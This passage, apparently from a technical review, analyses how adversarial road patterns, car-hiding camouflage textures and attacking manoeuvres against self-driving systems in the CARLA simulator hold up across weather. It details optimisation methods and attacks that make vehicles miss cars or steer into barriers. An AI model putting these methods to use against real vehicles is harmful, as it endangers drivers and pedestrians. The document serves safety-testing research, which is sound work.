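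The developers' own driving tests suggest a reason for that difference between the two measures. In the town where it had trained, the unattacked driver covered these distances between offences:

| Kilometres between offences | Training weather | Held-back weather |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the opposite lane | 33.4 | 57.3 |
| Hitting a static object | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Hitting another car | 3.3 | 1.9 |

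In unfamiliar weather, the driver kept to its lane better but hit other cars more often. This could help explain why traffic added more penalty points to the attacks under cloud than in any other condition. Some of those points may come from the driver already being worse at avoiding cars under cloud, rather than from the patterns working better there. This is a conjecture, because the figures for unfamiliar weather also include soft rain at sunset, and the developers ran only 25 trips for each combination of task, town and weather group.

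Training can also prepare a driver for weather it has not encountered. Dosovitskiy and colleagues randomly varied the brightness, contrast and colour saturation of the training images and added blur and noise. In an earlier paper on the same training method, *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), leaving out such changes cut the driver's success rate from 88% to 80% in the town where it had trained and from 64% to 0% in a new town. The researchers also trained a small robotic truck, mostly in sunny weather, and tested it under overcast skies. It needed an average of 0.67 human interventions per run when trained with the varied images and 39 when trained without them, though the second figure comes from a single run because the researchers wanted to avoid breaking the truck.

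This tolerance could help or hurt an attacker. A network that has learned to steer the same way in bright and dull images may follow the real lane more reliably in dull light, but it may also keep responding to a painted pattern that has dulled. Training on random changes to the whole image does not prepare the network for a reflection that covers only the pattern. The paper removed all the image changes together and tested no attacks, so its results cannot show whether the tolerance helps or hurts an attacker.

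Other drivers were trained in quite different conditions. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes CARLA studies that trained drivers in mild weather and tested them in heavy rain or at sunset. In one, the driver was trained in the late evening and tested at clear noon. An attack optimised at noon would start from weather unfamiliar to that driver, so the retention ratios measured on Yang and colleagues' driver may poorly predict how much of its effect the attack would keep in other weather.

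### What has been tested one factor at a time?

To isolate a cause, researchers have to change one factor and keep the rest of the scene fixed. The closest comparisons fall short in different ways:

| Suspected cause | Closest comparison | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Yang and colleagues, clear noon and clear sunset | The sun's height, colour and brightness changed together |
| Cloud | Yang and colleagues, clear noon and cloudy noon | The cloudy weather was also new to the driver |
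| Rain streaks or a wet road | Yang and colleagues, clear noon and rainy noon | The rain setting probably changed both, and cloud as well |
| Reflections from a low sun | Sun and colleagues, cloudy sunset | Several settings varied, and the patterns changed during the drive |
| Fog | Vassilev and colleagues, the grid of 972 runs | The test measured detection of a stop sign, not steering |

The evidence is best for fog because every level of fog in the grid appeared with the same mix of cloud, rain, sun position and obstruction, so averaging over those settings isolates its effect. For the detector YOLOv8, average confidence fell as fog thickened at all four levels of obstruction. However, the number of runs grows quickly as levels are added. Testing five levels of each weather setting instead of three would have required 12,500 runs, and Vassilev and colleagues name this growth as a main limitation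 of their method.

None of these experiments isolated the effect of camera exposure or training weather on an attack. Isolating training weather would require training two copies of the same driving model that differ only in the weather they have seen, then attacking both with the same patterns. The effects of rain would be easier to separate because CARLA has independent settings for road wetness and rainfall. A researcher could take a pattern found at noon and replay it on a wet road under a dry sky, then on a dry road in falling rain.

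## Does optimising over many weather conditions make an attack transfer better?

A search tuned to clear noon can be broadened to include several kinds of weather. Experiments with textures that hide cars from detectors suggest that this helps, but much less than the headline comparisons imply, and in one test it made the attack slightly worse.

### Average effect and worst case

The standard method is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. It maximises the average effect over a chosen distribution of conditions. For weather, this means

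maximise over p: Σ q(w) × effect(p, w), summed over all weather conditions w

where p is the pattern and q(w) is the weight of condition w, with the weights adding up to 1. Computing the full average at every step would be slow, so the program draws a few conditions at random, calculates a gradient for each and changes the pattern according to their average. For three-dimensional objects, Athalye and colleagues used 40 rendered views per step and carried over up to 80% of them to the next step to save rendering time.

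"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" optimised the surface of a 3D-printed turtle over random viewpoints, camera noise, printing errors and lighting that ranged from half to double the normal brightness. An image classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

Yang and colleagues' road search already does something similar with viewpoints, but not with weather.

Worst-case optimisation instead looks for the pattern whose weakest result is as strong as possible:

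maximise over p: the minimum of effect(p, w) over all w

The two goals can favour different patterns, and neither has to favour the best pattern for noon. Suppose four patterns have these penalties:

| Invented penalties | Noon | Cloud | Rain | Sunset | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3.75 | 1 |
| Pattern B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4.75 | 2 |
| Pattern C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4 |
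| Pattern D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2.25 | 0 |

A search using only noon conditions picks A, an equally weighted average picks B, and a worst-case search picks C. If noon counts for 70% and each of the other conditions for 10%, A's weighted average is higher than B's (5.7 against 5.5).

Athalye and colleagues point out that their method gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution. Even inside it, an attack that works on average can fail in some conditions. Sun and colleagues optimised JackZebra's patterns against varied weather, and the attack still fell short in heavy rain. A broader distribution also generally requires a more visible change to the object, and if it is too broad, there may be no pattern that works throughout. These limits may matter less for a texture that covers a whole car than for a few rectangles on a road, which have far fewer adjustable parameters.

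### RAUCA's 16 training conditions

The main test of varied weather is RAUCA, a method for designing car textures that Zhou, Lyu and colleagues presented in *RAUCA* (2024) and revised in *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024). The most important comparison is with an earlier texture from *ACTIVE* by Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023). They varied the car model, its location and the camera angle, and randomly changed the images' brightness and contrast, but they list no variation in weather.

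RAUCA starts with CARLA images of a plain car in each kind of weather. A renderer draws the same car with the candidate texture but without the weather. A neural network then estimates from the CARLA image how light and fog change the car's appearance, and the program applies the result to each pixel:

final colour = drawn colour × factor + offset

This resembles Yang and colleagues' linear colour rule, but it uses a separate factor and offset for every pixel of every image, so it can represent a shadow across half a door. The program pastes the car back into its background, runs the detector YOLOv3 on the image and backpropagates the gradient to the texture.

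For the final version, Zhou and colleagues combined four sun altitudes (−90°, 10°, 45° and 90°) with four fog densities (0, 25, 50 and 90). They then tested the texture in those 16 conditions and in 16 new ones: cloud, wet roads and three strengths of rain, each at noon, sunset and night, plus a dust storm. The training images contained no rain. The scores below are average precision (AP) for the car, averaged over six detectors, so a lower score means a stronger attack:

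| Mean AP for the car | 16 training conditions | 16 new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 0.751 | 0.729 |
| ACTIVE | 0.220 | 0.230 |
| RAUCA, final version | 0.082 | 0.084 |

ACTIVE held up almost as well as RAUCA in new weather, even though it was trained without the varied images to which Zhou and colleagues attribute RAUCA's strong result. Compared with the ordinary car, RAUCA lowered AP by 0.669 in its training conditions and by 0.645 in the new ones, retaining 96% of its effect. ACTIVE's reductions were 0.531 and 0.499, which is 94%. The new conditions apparently didn't weaken either texture much. Zhou and colleagues note that their training set included darkness and dense fog, which are more extreme than most real weather.

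RAUCA's texture was clearly stronger than ACTIVE's in both sets. A random texture only lowered AP to 0.591 in the new conditions, so optimisation accounts for most of the effect. The comparison with ACTIVE cannot show how much of RAUCA's advantage comes from optimising over weather, because the two methods also differ in their renderers, their training objectives and how they wrap a texture around the car.

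### How much did the weather contribute?

The revised paper includes ablations, experiments that change one part of a method at a time. One of them compares a texture optimised in CARLA's default weather with one optimised in 16 kinds of weather, with everything else the same:

| Change to the method | Mean AP before | Mean AP after |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of weather to the original 16 | 0.233 | 0.17 |
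| Original 16 to the improved 16, with new viewpoints and surface material | 0.17 | 0.082 |
| Renderer without weather effects to one with them | 0.201 | 0.091 |
| Renderer with weather effects to the final renderer | 0.091 | 0.082 |
| No random image changes to random image changes | 0.095 | 0.082 |

Only the first row isolates the effect of varied weather. In that row, AP fell by about 0.06, roughly a quarter, and it fell for all six detectors if one apparent misprint is corrected. The paper lists 0.901 for the detector YOLOX, but its reported average implies 0.301. This is good evidence that varied weather helps, although it comes from only one texture of each kind.

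The gain in the second row is larger, but several changes could have caused it. The original set had two sun altitudes below the horizon, −90° and −30°, which look equally dark in CARLA, so half of its conditions were night. The improved set replaced one of them with a low sun. It also varied the camera positions and swapped car paint for a material like the printed stickers the team planned to use on scale models. According to the paper's appendix, the test cars had the sticker material too, which would have favoured the improved set.

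The ablation scores appear to come from the training conditions, since the final score of 0.082 matches the one for those conditions. They therefore show that varied training helps across those kinds of weather, but not whether it helps in rain, which neither training set contained. Zhou and colleagues also don't report how well the single-weather texture worked in its own weather. Without that score, we can't calculate how much of its effect it lost in other weather, or tell whether the varied texture works better in fog and darkness but worse in the default weather.

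The earlier paper shows that varied weather can backfire. Zhou and colleagues combined each kind of training set with two renderers and measured AP with YOLOv3:

| AP with YOLOv3 | Renderer without weather effects | Renderer with weather effects |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of weather | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 16 kinds of weather | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Optimising over varied weather strengthened the attack by 0.12 with the better renderer but weakened it by 0.04 with the older one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the older renderer drew the same brightly lit car in front of every background, including foggy and dark ones, and that these unrealistic images misdirected the search. They did not test this explanation, and the 0.04 difference is small and comes from one pair of textures. The explanation is still plausible, and it would also apply to painted roads, because adding sunset recordings to Yang and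 colleagues' search while keeping the noon colour rule would produce the same kind of mismatch.

Randomly changing the finished image is an easier way to add variety than simulating weather. In Suryanto and colleagues' ablation, random scaling, shifting, brightness and contrast lowered YOLOv3's AP from about 0.59 to 0.41 on average, without any simulated weather. In RAUCA, where the training images were already varied, similar changes lowered AP by only 0.013. The two results come from different tests, but they suggest that random image changes and varied training images provide some of the same benefit.

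Other details of a test can affect its results more than the weather does. Zhou and colleagues used ACTIVE's published texture in both papers. Its mean AP in new weather was about 0.52 in the earlier paper and 0.23 in the later one, which used a different surface material and added steeper camera angles. Switching from the first set of weather conditions to the second changed ACTIVE's mean AP by only 0.03 in the earlier paper and 0.01 in the later one.

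### Scale models in real light

Zhou and colleagues also printed the textures, stuck them on 1:12 models of an Audi E-Tron and photographed each car 576 times in sunlight, shadow and low light. Averaged over the six detectors, AP was 0.924 for the plain car, 0.497 for ACTIVE, 0.477 for the original RAUCA and 0.448 for the final version. The final version of RAUCA beat ACTIVE by 0.049, about a third of its lead in simulation.

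Much of that lead came from YOLOv3, the detector that both methods had attacked during optimisation, where RAUCA scored 0.298 and ACTIVE 0.427. On the other five detectors, the average lead was only 0.033, and on Faster R-CNN the two textures were practically equal (0.471 and 0.472). The paper doesn't give separate scores for sunlight, shadow and dark light, so these results don't show how much of its effect either texture kept when the light changed.

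The earlier scale-model test does separate the conditions, and it comes closer to a measurement of weather transfer. It used YOLOv3 only:

| AP for the car | Noon | Afternoon | Night | Artificial fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.728 | 0.721 |
| ACTIVE | 0.253 | 0.264 | 0.242 | 0.163 |
| RAUCA, original version | 0.252 | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.200 |

The textures were almost equally strong at noon, which makes the other columns easy to compare. Compared with the plain car, RAUCA lowered AP by 0.558 at noon and 0.591 at night. ACTIVE lowered it by 0.557 at noon but only 0.486 at night, or 87% of its noon effect. This is what one would expect if training in darkness helped.

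The order reversed in fog, where ACTIVE kept all of the effect it had at noon and RAUCA kept 93%, even though fog was the other condition that Zhou and colleagues had varied in training. They made the fog with a smoke machine on a tabletop road and point out that they couldn't keep its density constant. They photographed each car five times from each of 24 angles, so the 120 photographs of each car are far from independent. The fog result doesn't support varied training, but it is too uncertain to count against it.

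### Newer textures

Later work has produced stronger textures, and the best explanation for much of the improvement is better optimisation. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, used 20,000 CARLA images from varied angles and distances. They mention no variation in weather, although they say they followed earlier studies, including RAUCA, so their images may have contained some. They tested the textures in five conditions with YOLOv3:

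| AP for the car | Noon | Sunset | Night | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| ACTIVE | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| RAUCA | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Liang and colleagues' texture | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The new texture hid the car almost completely in every condition, including the fog and darkness used in RAUCA's training. All three textures were least effective at noon, unlike Yang and colleagues' road patterns, which worked best then. Liang and colleagues suspect that overexposure weakened the textures at noon.

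Liang and colleagues' method addresses a weakness of averaging, which is that changes to the texture can cancel out when different views need opposite ones. The same could happen with weather. Suppose the attack needs a change of (+3, +1) in two colour values for the noon images and (−3, +1) for the sunset images. The average is (0, +1), which leaves the first value unchanged but helps the attack a little in both conditions. Their method starts with the view in which the attack is doing worst and removes from each later gradient whatever overlaps with the earlier ones. If the attack is doing worse at noon, the update becomes (+1.2, +1.4), which helps much more than the average at noon but sets the attack back somewhat at sunset.

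In their ablation, this step lowered AP from 0.12 to 0.09. A separate step, which spreads each update to neighbouring points on the car that the camera missed, lowered it to 0.03. Neither step involves weather. Together they lowered AP by about 0.10, which is more than varied weather alone did in the RAUCA ablation, though the tests differ.

*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these textures in six kinds of CARLA weather, again with six detectors. The ordinary car had a mean AP of 0.613. ACTIVE lowered it to 0.238. The original RAUCA was hardly any better at 0.226, despite being trained in 16 conditions. RAUCA's revised version reached 0.133 and Liang and colleagues' texture 0.179. The research group's earlier method, PGA, reached 0.157 even though it could not simulate changes in light or weather. Evidently, a texture can work in many conditions without being optimised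 over varied weather.

The new method, R-PGA, reached 0.068. It can relight the car and its background during the search, and it also moves away from plain averaging. Lou and colleagues argue that an average tolerates a few conditions in which the attack fails badly. A true worst-case search would have to find the hardest condition again at every step, which is too slow, so they keep a running difficulty score s for each combination of camera position and lighting and sample the difficult ones more often:

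probability of choosing combination i = exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

A small τ concentrates the search on the hardest cases, and a large one makes all cases about equally likely to be chosen. The team set τ to 1. If each score converges to a detection confidence between 0 and 1, the hardest case is at most about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the easiest. The method would then be closer to a weighted average than to a worst-case search.

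Lou and colleagues chart difficult cases by camera angle, averaging over other conditions, including weather. Their results agree with Phute and colleagues' 2026 retest, in which RAUCA remained effective in all nine kinds of weather but became less effective when the camera moved. For car textures, changes in viewpoint may be a harder problem than changes in weather.

None of these experiments involves a car that steers in response to the pattern. They also test hiding attacks, whereas a pattern painted on a road must stay visible to work. Optimising the pattern over varied weather could therefore matter more for a painted road, or the conditions could conflict so much that no single pattern works well in all of them.

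### What a broad search can miss

An attacker who has to paint a road once and leave it has good reason to optimise the attack's average effect across weather conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. A safety tester instead wants to find as many of the driver's weaknesses as possible.

In the invented table, pattern D has no effect by day but causes 9 penalty points at sunset. A noon search, an average search and a worst-case search would all miss it. The tester would probably report pattern B, which causes 2 points at sunset, and might conclude that a low sun protects the car. A search run only at sunset would find D. A dangerous enough weakness matters even if it appears for only an hour a day.

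One advantage of a broad search over separate ones is that it can find a pattern that works in every condition. Such a pattern points to an error the driver makes regardless of the light, for example mistaking a painted edge for a kerb, and developers may want to fix that error first. Separate searches can find four different patterns without showing whether they exploit the same error.

Running a joint search as well as the separate ones need not take much more simulator time. Yang and colleagues' gradient method takes 61 simulator runs to prepare one road in one condition, so four conditions would take at most 244. The joint search could reuse the same recordings and colour rules, and would need extra simulator time only for the final test drives. But Bayesian optimisation drives the road for every candidate, so scoring each pattern in four conditions would lengthen the search from 7–25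 hours per road to 28–100 hours.

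## Do dangerous manoeuvres transfer across weather as painted patterns do?

An adversarial driving scenario can consist of just a manoeuvre, such as another car cutting in at the wrong moment or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The closest thing to a transfer test for such manoeuvres used Acero, a program that searches CARLA for ways one car can make another fail. Its attacks succeeded in 37% of replays against one driving system and 23% against another across 14 kinds of weather. Yang and colleagues' five-rectangle patterns kept 66% to 88% of their noon penalty. But the two results measure different things, and much of the loss in the Acero test probably had little to do with the weather.

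### Sight and grip

Bad weather can change the outcome of a cut-in in two ways. It can affect what the sensors pick up, so that the driver notices the other car late or misjudges its path. It can also make the road slippery, so that a driver who notices in time still can't stop. Grip is often a side issue for a painted pattern, which works by misdirecting the steering, but it matters a great deal in an emergency stop. The textbook formula is

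braking distance = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed in metres per second, μ is the friction between tyres and road, and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. With illustrative friction values, a car at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres on a dry road (μ = 0.8) and about 20 metres on a wet one (μ = 0.5). Suppose a pedestrian steps out and is 15 metres away when the brakes engage. The car stops in time on the dry road and hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h on the wet one.

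CARLA simulates only the first effect, because its weather settings don't change vehicle physics. Each wheel has its own friction value, which in version 0.9.11, the version Acero's developers used to test openpilot, defaults to 2.0 whatever the weather. A user can add slippery patches, which CARLA's *How to add friction triggers* describes as boxes that change the friction of any wheel inside them. Rain doesn't create these boxes, so the user has to set the position, size and friction of each one. The traffic simulator SUMO stores friction as a property of the lane, and only vehicles with an optional friction device slow down when it is low. The current version of CARLA, 1.0, runs on a newer engine, so testers should check whether it handles grip the same way.

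A rain test in CARLA therefore probably understates the danger of manoeuvres that leave the victim little room to brake. This may not hold for every attack, because on a real wet road the attacking car would also lose grip and might not manage the same swerve. Simulated rain also doesn't degrade laser scanners or radar, so it is an easy test for a driving system that uses them to locate other cars.

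### How Acero builds an attack

Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, gave Acero control of one car near the victim. At the first step, the program divides the area that this car could reach next into a grid and tries a throttle, brake and steering command for each cell. It scores every command by the safety margin it leaves the victim. For collisions, this is

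margin = time to collision − time needed to stop

where the time to collision is the gap to the other object divided by the closing speed. In car-following tests, the program also subtracts a human reaction time. For lane keeping, the margin is the distance to the area that the victim must not enter. Acero keeps the command that shrinks the margin most, looks for the next one in the same direction, and continues until the margin is gone or it reaches a limit on the number of commands.

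After each trial, the program has to rewind the scene. It restarts the simulation and repeats all the earlier commands, because jumping straight back would leave old camera frames in the driving software's memory.

To look innocent, the attacking car must obey signals, stay on the correct side of the road, keep a safe distance and hit nobody, and it may use at most 60% of full throttle, braking or steering. In one successful attack, it brakes in front of the victim shortly before a bend and blocks the view for about a second, then speeds up and turns. The victim misses the bend and drives over the pavement into a concrete wall.

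In 7,000 tests, Acero found 341 attacks. Of these, 219 worked against openpilot, a driver-assistance system that relied on a camera in these tests, and 122 against Autoware, a more complete system that also uses a laser scanner. The attacks were not all found under the same conditions. Half of the tests ran in CARLA's default weather with only the road users that the task required, while the other half added traffic and drew the weather at random. The formula in the paper's appendix implies that about 42% of those random scenes had rain, always with a precipitation setting of at least 70.

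### Twenty-eight attacks in 14 kinds of weather

Song and colleagues sorted the 341 attacks into 28 groups with similar paths and picked one attack at random from each group. They then replayed the exact commands of these 28 attacks in each of CARLA's 14 weather presets. A replay counted as a success if the victim failed its task and the attacking car still kept to its own rules.

| Victim's task | System | Attacks | Successful replays |
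|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | openpilot | 5 | 25 of 70 (36%) |
| Follow the car ahead | openpilot | 8 | 42 of 112 (38%) |
| Avoid a static obstacle | Autoware | 3 | 18 of 42 (43%) |
| React to a lane change or cut-in | Autoware | 4 | 2 of 56 (4%) |
| React to an oncoming vehicle | Autoware | 5 | 15 of 70 (21%) |
| React to pedestrians and cyclists | Autoware | 3 | 13 of 42 (31%) |

None of the 28 attacks worked in all 14 presets. The most persistent one worked in ten, and four worked in none. The paper also gives success rates of 21.4% in rainy weather and 29.1% in other weather, but these are inconsistent with the table, which adds up to 115 successes in 392 replays, or 29.3%. The overall rate can't be higher than the rates for both rainy and other weather.

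Song and colleagues conclude from their driving logs that rain and sunset disrupted the attacking car, which then hit other vehicles and so broke its own rules. The collisions may well have happened, but the weather can't have disrupted the attacking car directly, because that car followed a fixed list of commands without sensing its surroundings, and its tyres gripped as well in rain as in sunshine. More likely, the rain changed the victim car's view, the victim braked or steered differently, and the attacking car couldn't react. Such a crash counts as a failed attack, even though it is unsafe.

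Several details suggest that many of the attacks would have failed when replayed in any weather. Autoware locates objects in three dimensions mainly with its laser scanner, which CARLA's weather doesn't affect, yet attacks on it carried over less often than those on openpilot. This comparison is rough, because the two systems performed different tasks and Autoware also uses cameras. The lane-change results are harder to attribute to the weather. The researchers traced two of the four lane-change attacks to a wrongly set parameter in Autoware's planning software, which doesn't change with the weather. Since three of the four never worked in the replays, at least one of these two failed in all 14 weather presets.

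Small errors in the commands reduced the attacks' success about as much as the change of weather did. In a separate test, Song and colleagues altered each throttle, brake and steering command by up to 5% and replayed every attack ten times. The attacks succeeded in 25% of replays against openpilot and 27% against Autoware. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that a human driver could carry out the attacks, which is fair, since an attacker may need only one success. But these slight changes were also enough to make most replays fail.

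The missing control is a set of exact replays in the original weather. Openpilot's 36.8% would be a retention ratio of 0.37 if those replays had always succeeded, but 0.92 if they had succeeded only 40% of the time, in which case the weather would hardly have mattered. The search relied on replays to rewind, which is some reason to think they were fairly repeatable. But a search can adjust its next command when a replay drifts slightly, which isn't possible with a finished list of commands. According to the paper, one replay takes about 164 seconds with openpilot and 326 seconds with Autoware, so ten control replays of each of the 28 attacks would have taken about 20 hours in total.

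### A cut-in that needs a wet road

One of Acero's attacks depends directly on the weather. The victim car, running openpilot, drives in the left-hand lane of a wet motorway with the sun overhead. Sunlight reflects off patches of the road into its camera, leaving white areas where it can't see other cars. The attacking car moves sharply into one of these patches just ahead, so that it seems to appear suddenly, and openpilot steers left into the barrier.

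Song and colleagues replayed this manoeuvre in varied conditions and found that it worked only on a wet, reflective road with the sun overhead rather than behind the victim. A search in dry weather would have missed it. The manoeuvre also depends on location, because CARLA always puts its puddles in the same spots. Unlike most weather studies, the paper diagnoses the cause from replays and logs, but it does not report the number of repeats.

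Acero's researchers attribute 13 of the 28 groups of attacks to a blocked view. A lorry hides a bend in sunshine as well as in rain, so these attacks should transfer across weather better than those that exploit glare or a faint outline. This remains a guess, because nobody has tested it and the paper doesn't break down its weather results by cause.

### Pedestrians and faulty traffic lights

Scripted emergencies avoid the problem of fragile commands. Natan and Miura (2022), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Semantic Depth Cloud Mapping and Multi-agent*, made pedestrians and cyclists cross suddenly and gave conflicting streams of traffic a green light at the same time. They triggered these events as the car approached, so the timing adapted to its speed. They ran six learned drivers and an expert program over ten long routes, three times at clear noon and once in each of the 14 presets.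 These are CARLA driving scores, so higher is better:

| Driver | Noon, normal traffic | Noon, emergencies | Points lost | 14 presets, normal traffic | 14 presets, emergencies | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS (camera) | 8.3 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| AIM (camera) | 41.2 | 25.5 | 15.7 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 9.4 |
| Late fusion (camera and laser) | 42.8 | 35.3 | 7.5 | 36.9 | 22.6 | 14.3 |
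| Geometric fusion (camera and laser) | 37.3 | 32.4 | 4.9 | 20.4 | 14.8 | 5.6 |
| TransFuser (camera and laser) | 35.3 | 24.7 | 10.5 | 16.7 | 11.2 | 5.5 |
| Natan and Miura's driver (camera with depth) | 48.4 | 36.0 | 12.4 | 47.1 | 31.1 | 16.1 |
| Expert program | 73.6 | 41.6 | 32.0 | 75.8 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

In runs with emergencies, every driver except AIM scored lower across the 14 presets than at noon. AIM's score rose from 25.5 to 30.2. Natan and Miura suggest that varied weather improved the features AIM extracts from its camera, which it relies on entirely. But better features should also have helped in normal traffic, where AIM's score fell slightly.

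Chance is a simpler explanation, and the expert program's scores show how much it can matter. The expert gets its information from the simulator, not from a camera, so CARLA's weather shouldn't affect it, yet its 14 scores with emergencies had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, more than AIM's 5.9. With only one run per preset, a low score in heavy rain could be due to the rain or to chance, and no calculation can separate the two. Averaging over 14 runs reduces the effect of chance, but the noon average includes only three. If AIM's noon runs varied as much as its others, the margin of error on its rise of 4.7 points would be about ±7.

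A deeper problem with reading any row of the table as transfer is that Natan and Miura trained each learned driver twice, once on clear-noon data for the noon tests and once on data from all weathers for the others. The two AIM scores therefore come from different networks as well as different weather. Retraining makes sense for comparing designs, which was the study's purpose, but it means the scores don't isolate the effect of weather.

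Driving scores fell most for the drivers with laser scanners, although CARLA's weather doesn't affect the scanners and these drivers didn't become more reckless. With emergencies, the geometric-fusion driver completed 65% of its routes at noon and only 20% across the presets, while its penalty factor improved from 0.60 to 0.87. Natan and Miura report that such drivers tend to wait at intersections for another vehicle to move first, and sometimes never set off. Their lower driving scores therefore reflect standing still, which is a different kind of failure from hitting a pedestrian.

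### Near misses in heavy weather

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that looks for near misses in failure-free runs. It uses the logged speeds and positions to predict where the car's path nearly crossed that of another road user. It then replays a few seconds around that moment, for instance ten, with a small change, such as a different model of car or a new steering angle for the nearest vehicle.

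In one test, the researchers changed only the weather. They replayed 776 clips with heavy cloud, fog and rain on a wet road, with the sun at 45 degrees, and recorded 46 collisions:

| Driver | Clips | Collisions in heavy weather | Collision rate | Rate in sunshine with altered traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 539 | 36 | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| TransFuser | 237 | 10 | 4.2% | 4.1% |

The last column comes from the tool's main experiment, which used more clips from the same town. Heavy weather alone seems to have been about as dangerous as tampering with the nearest road user. Of the 46 collisions, 34 were with vehicles at the side, eight were with pedestrians and four were rear-end collisions. Naziri and Stocco suggest that both drivers went more slowly, which prevented frontal crashes but caused some of the rear-end ones.

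Every clip came from a drive without failures, so the result concerns new failures that appear in bad weather and doesn't test whether old ones persist. It shows that a tester who discards a scene because the car handled it in sunshine may be discarding a dangerous one.

The 46 collisions may not all be due to the weather, because the paper doesn't report replaying the same clips unchanged in sunshine. Starting a simulation in the middle of a drive could itself cause accidents. Foresee saves each road user's location, direction and model, but the paper doesn't say whether it also saves speed.

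### Searching over weather and traffic together

Some test generators, including DriveFuzz, DeepQTest and ScenarioFuzz, change the weather and the traffic in the same search. They aim to find many different failures quickly, and they can do this well. Naziri and Stocco cite an average of 19 violations in six hours for DriveFuzz, which uses the car's physical state and a set of traffic rules to guide its search.

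A long list of failures in sun, rain and fog does not by itself show that manoeuvres dangerous in one condition are dangerous in the others. Each failure was found in one combination of weather and traffic, and the rainy failures may involve quite different manoeuvres from the sunny ones. A generator that spends more time in rain will also find more failures there.

Acero's results don't separate the effect of weather from that of traffic. When Song and colleagues added traffic and random weather together, successful attacks on openpilot's lane keeping fell from 63 to 38, while those on its car following rose from 40 to 78. They attribute the small decline across all tasks to the extra vehicles, which left the attacking car less room. That is plausible, but the weather changed too and could have contributed to either shift.

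To test whether these failures transfer, a researcher would replay each one several times per condition, changing only the weather, alongside unattacked baselines. The researcher must also decide when the other road user should move, a choice that doesn't arise with a painted road. Suppose a car covers the last 40 metres to a crossing at 36 km/h in clear weather and at 30 km/h in rain. It arrives 0.8 seconds later in the rain, which gives a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second time to get more than a metre further. A pedestrian on a fixed schedule might therefore escape, but one who steps out when the car is a set distance away would still be in its path. Replaying the fixed schedule shows whether one exact sequence of movements still causes a crash. To test whether the driver can handle the situation, the researcher would use the distance trigger.

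## What can these results tell us about the reliability of safety testing in simulators?

If an attack found at clear noon still works in simulated rain and at sunset, developers have good reason to look for a fault in the driver. Passing the same tests is much weaker evidence that the car is safe. Someone who replays a noon attack in other weather can draw four inferences:

- A failure that persists across simulated weathers is less likely to be an accident of one rendering.
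- A failure that disappears in other weather may still be real in its own.
- A pass at clear noon does not show that the car is safe in other conditions.
- Persistence within one simulator does not show that the failure occurs on a real road.

All four are sound, though it is easy to read too much into persistence.

### Persistence and disappearance

A painted pattern could work at noon because the driver has a general weakness, for example mistaking any painted edge for a kerb. It could also exploit an accident of the noon images, such as one exact shade of blue against one exact shade of grey. Or it could exploit an artefact that the simulator produces in all weather, perhaps in the way it smooths distant textures. An example with invented probabilities shows what a replay in cloud, rain and sunset adds:

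| Explanation | Probability before the replay | Chance that the attack would persist | Probability after it persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| General weakness | 50% | 60% | 63% |
| Accident of the noon images | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Artefact in all weather | 25% | 60% | 32% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, rescaled to add up to 100%. The noon accident is now an unlikely explanation, but the artefact is more likely than it was before the test, because it would persist in different weather as easily as a real weakness would. Testing more kinds of weather in the same simulator would not distinguish the artefact from a real weakness. That requires a different renderer or a physical test.

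Persistence across weather also doesn't imply persistence across other changes, such as the camera movements that weakened the RAUCA texture.

A failure can disappear for physical reasons when conditions change. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe reflective patches that are inconspicuous by day but make a car misread traffic signs at night, when its own headlights activate them. A tester who found such a patch at night and replayed the drive at noon would see no failure, but the patch would still be just as dangerous at night. The right check is to repeat the drive in the original condition. If the car fails in nine out of ten repeats there, a drive without a failure at noon is no reason to dismiss the result.

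The same patch shows that passing a test at noon proves little about safety at night. Even a night test in CARLA would miss the failure unless the tester's script turned on the headlights and the renderer modelled a surface that reflects light back towards its source. Naziri and Stocco's replays of failure-free drives led to collisions in heavy weather, which suggests that a pass in one condition also proves little about others in ordinary traffic.

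### From one renderer to another, and to a real car

Few studies have replayed an attack in a second renderer. Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues came close in *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering* (2023). They trained a neural radiance field, a learned model that can draw a scene from new viewpoints, on images of an intersection in CARLA. They added two small cars and three fire hydrants to this copy and adjusted their colours and positions to push a camera-based driver away from the centre of its lane. Then they placed the same objects in CARLA without further tuning.

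The score is the driver's total deviation from the lane centre, averaged over five attacks:

| Total deviation | Straight | Right turn | Left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, no attack | 1,166 | 1,315 | 1,448 |
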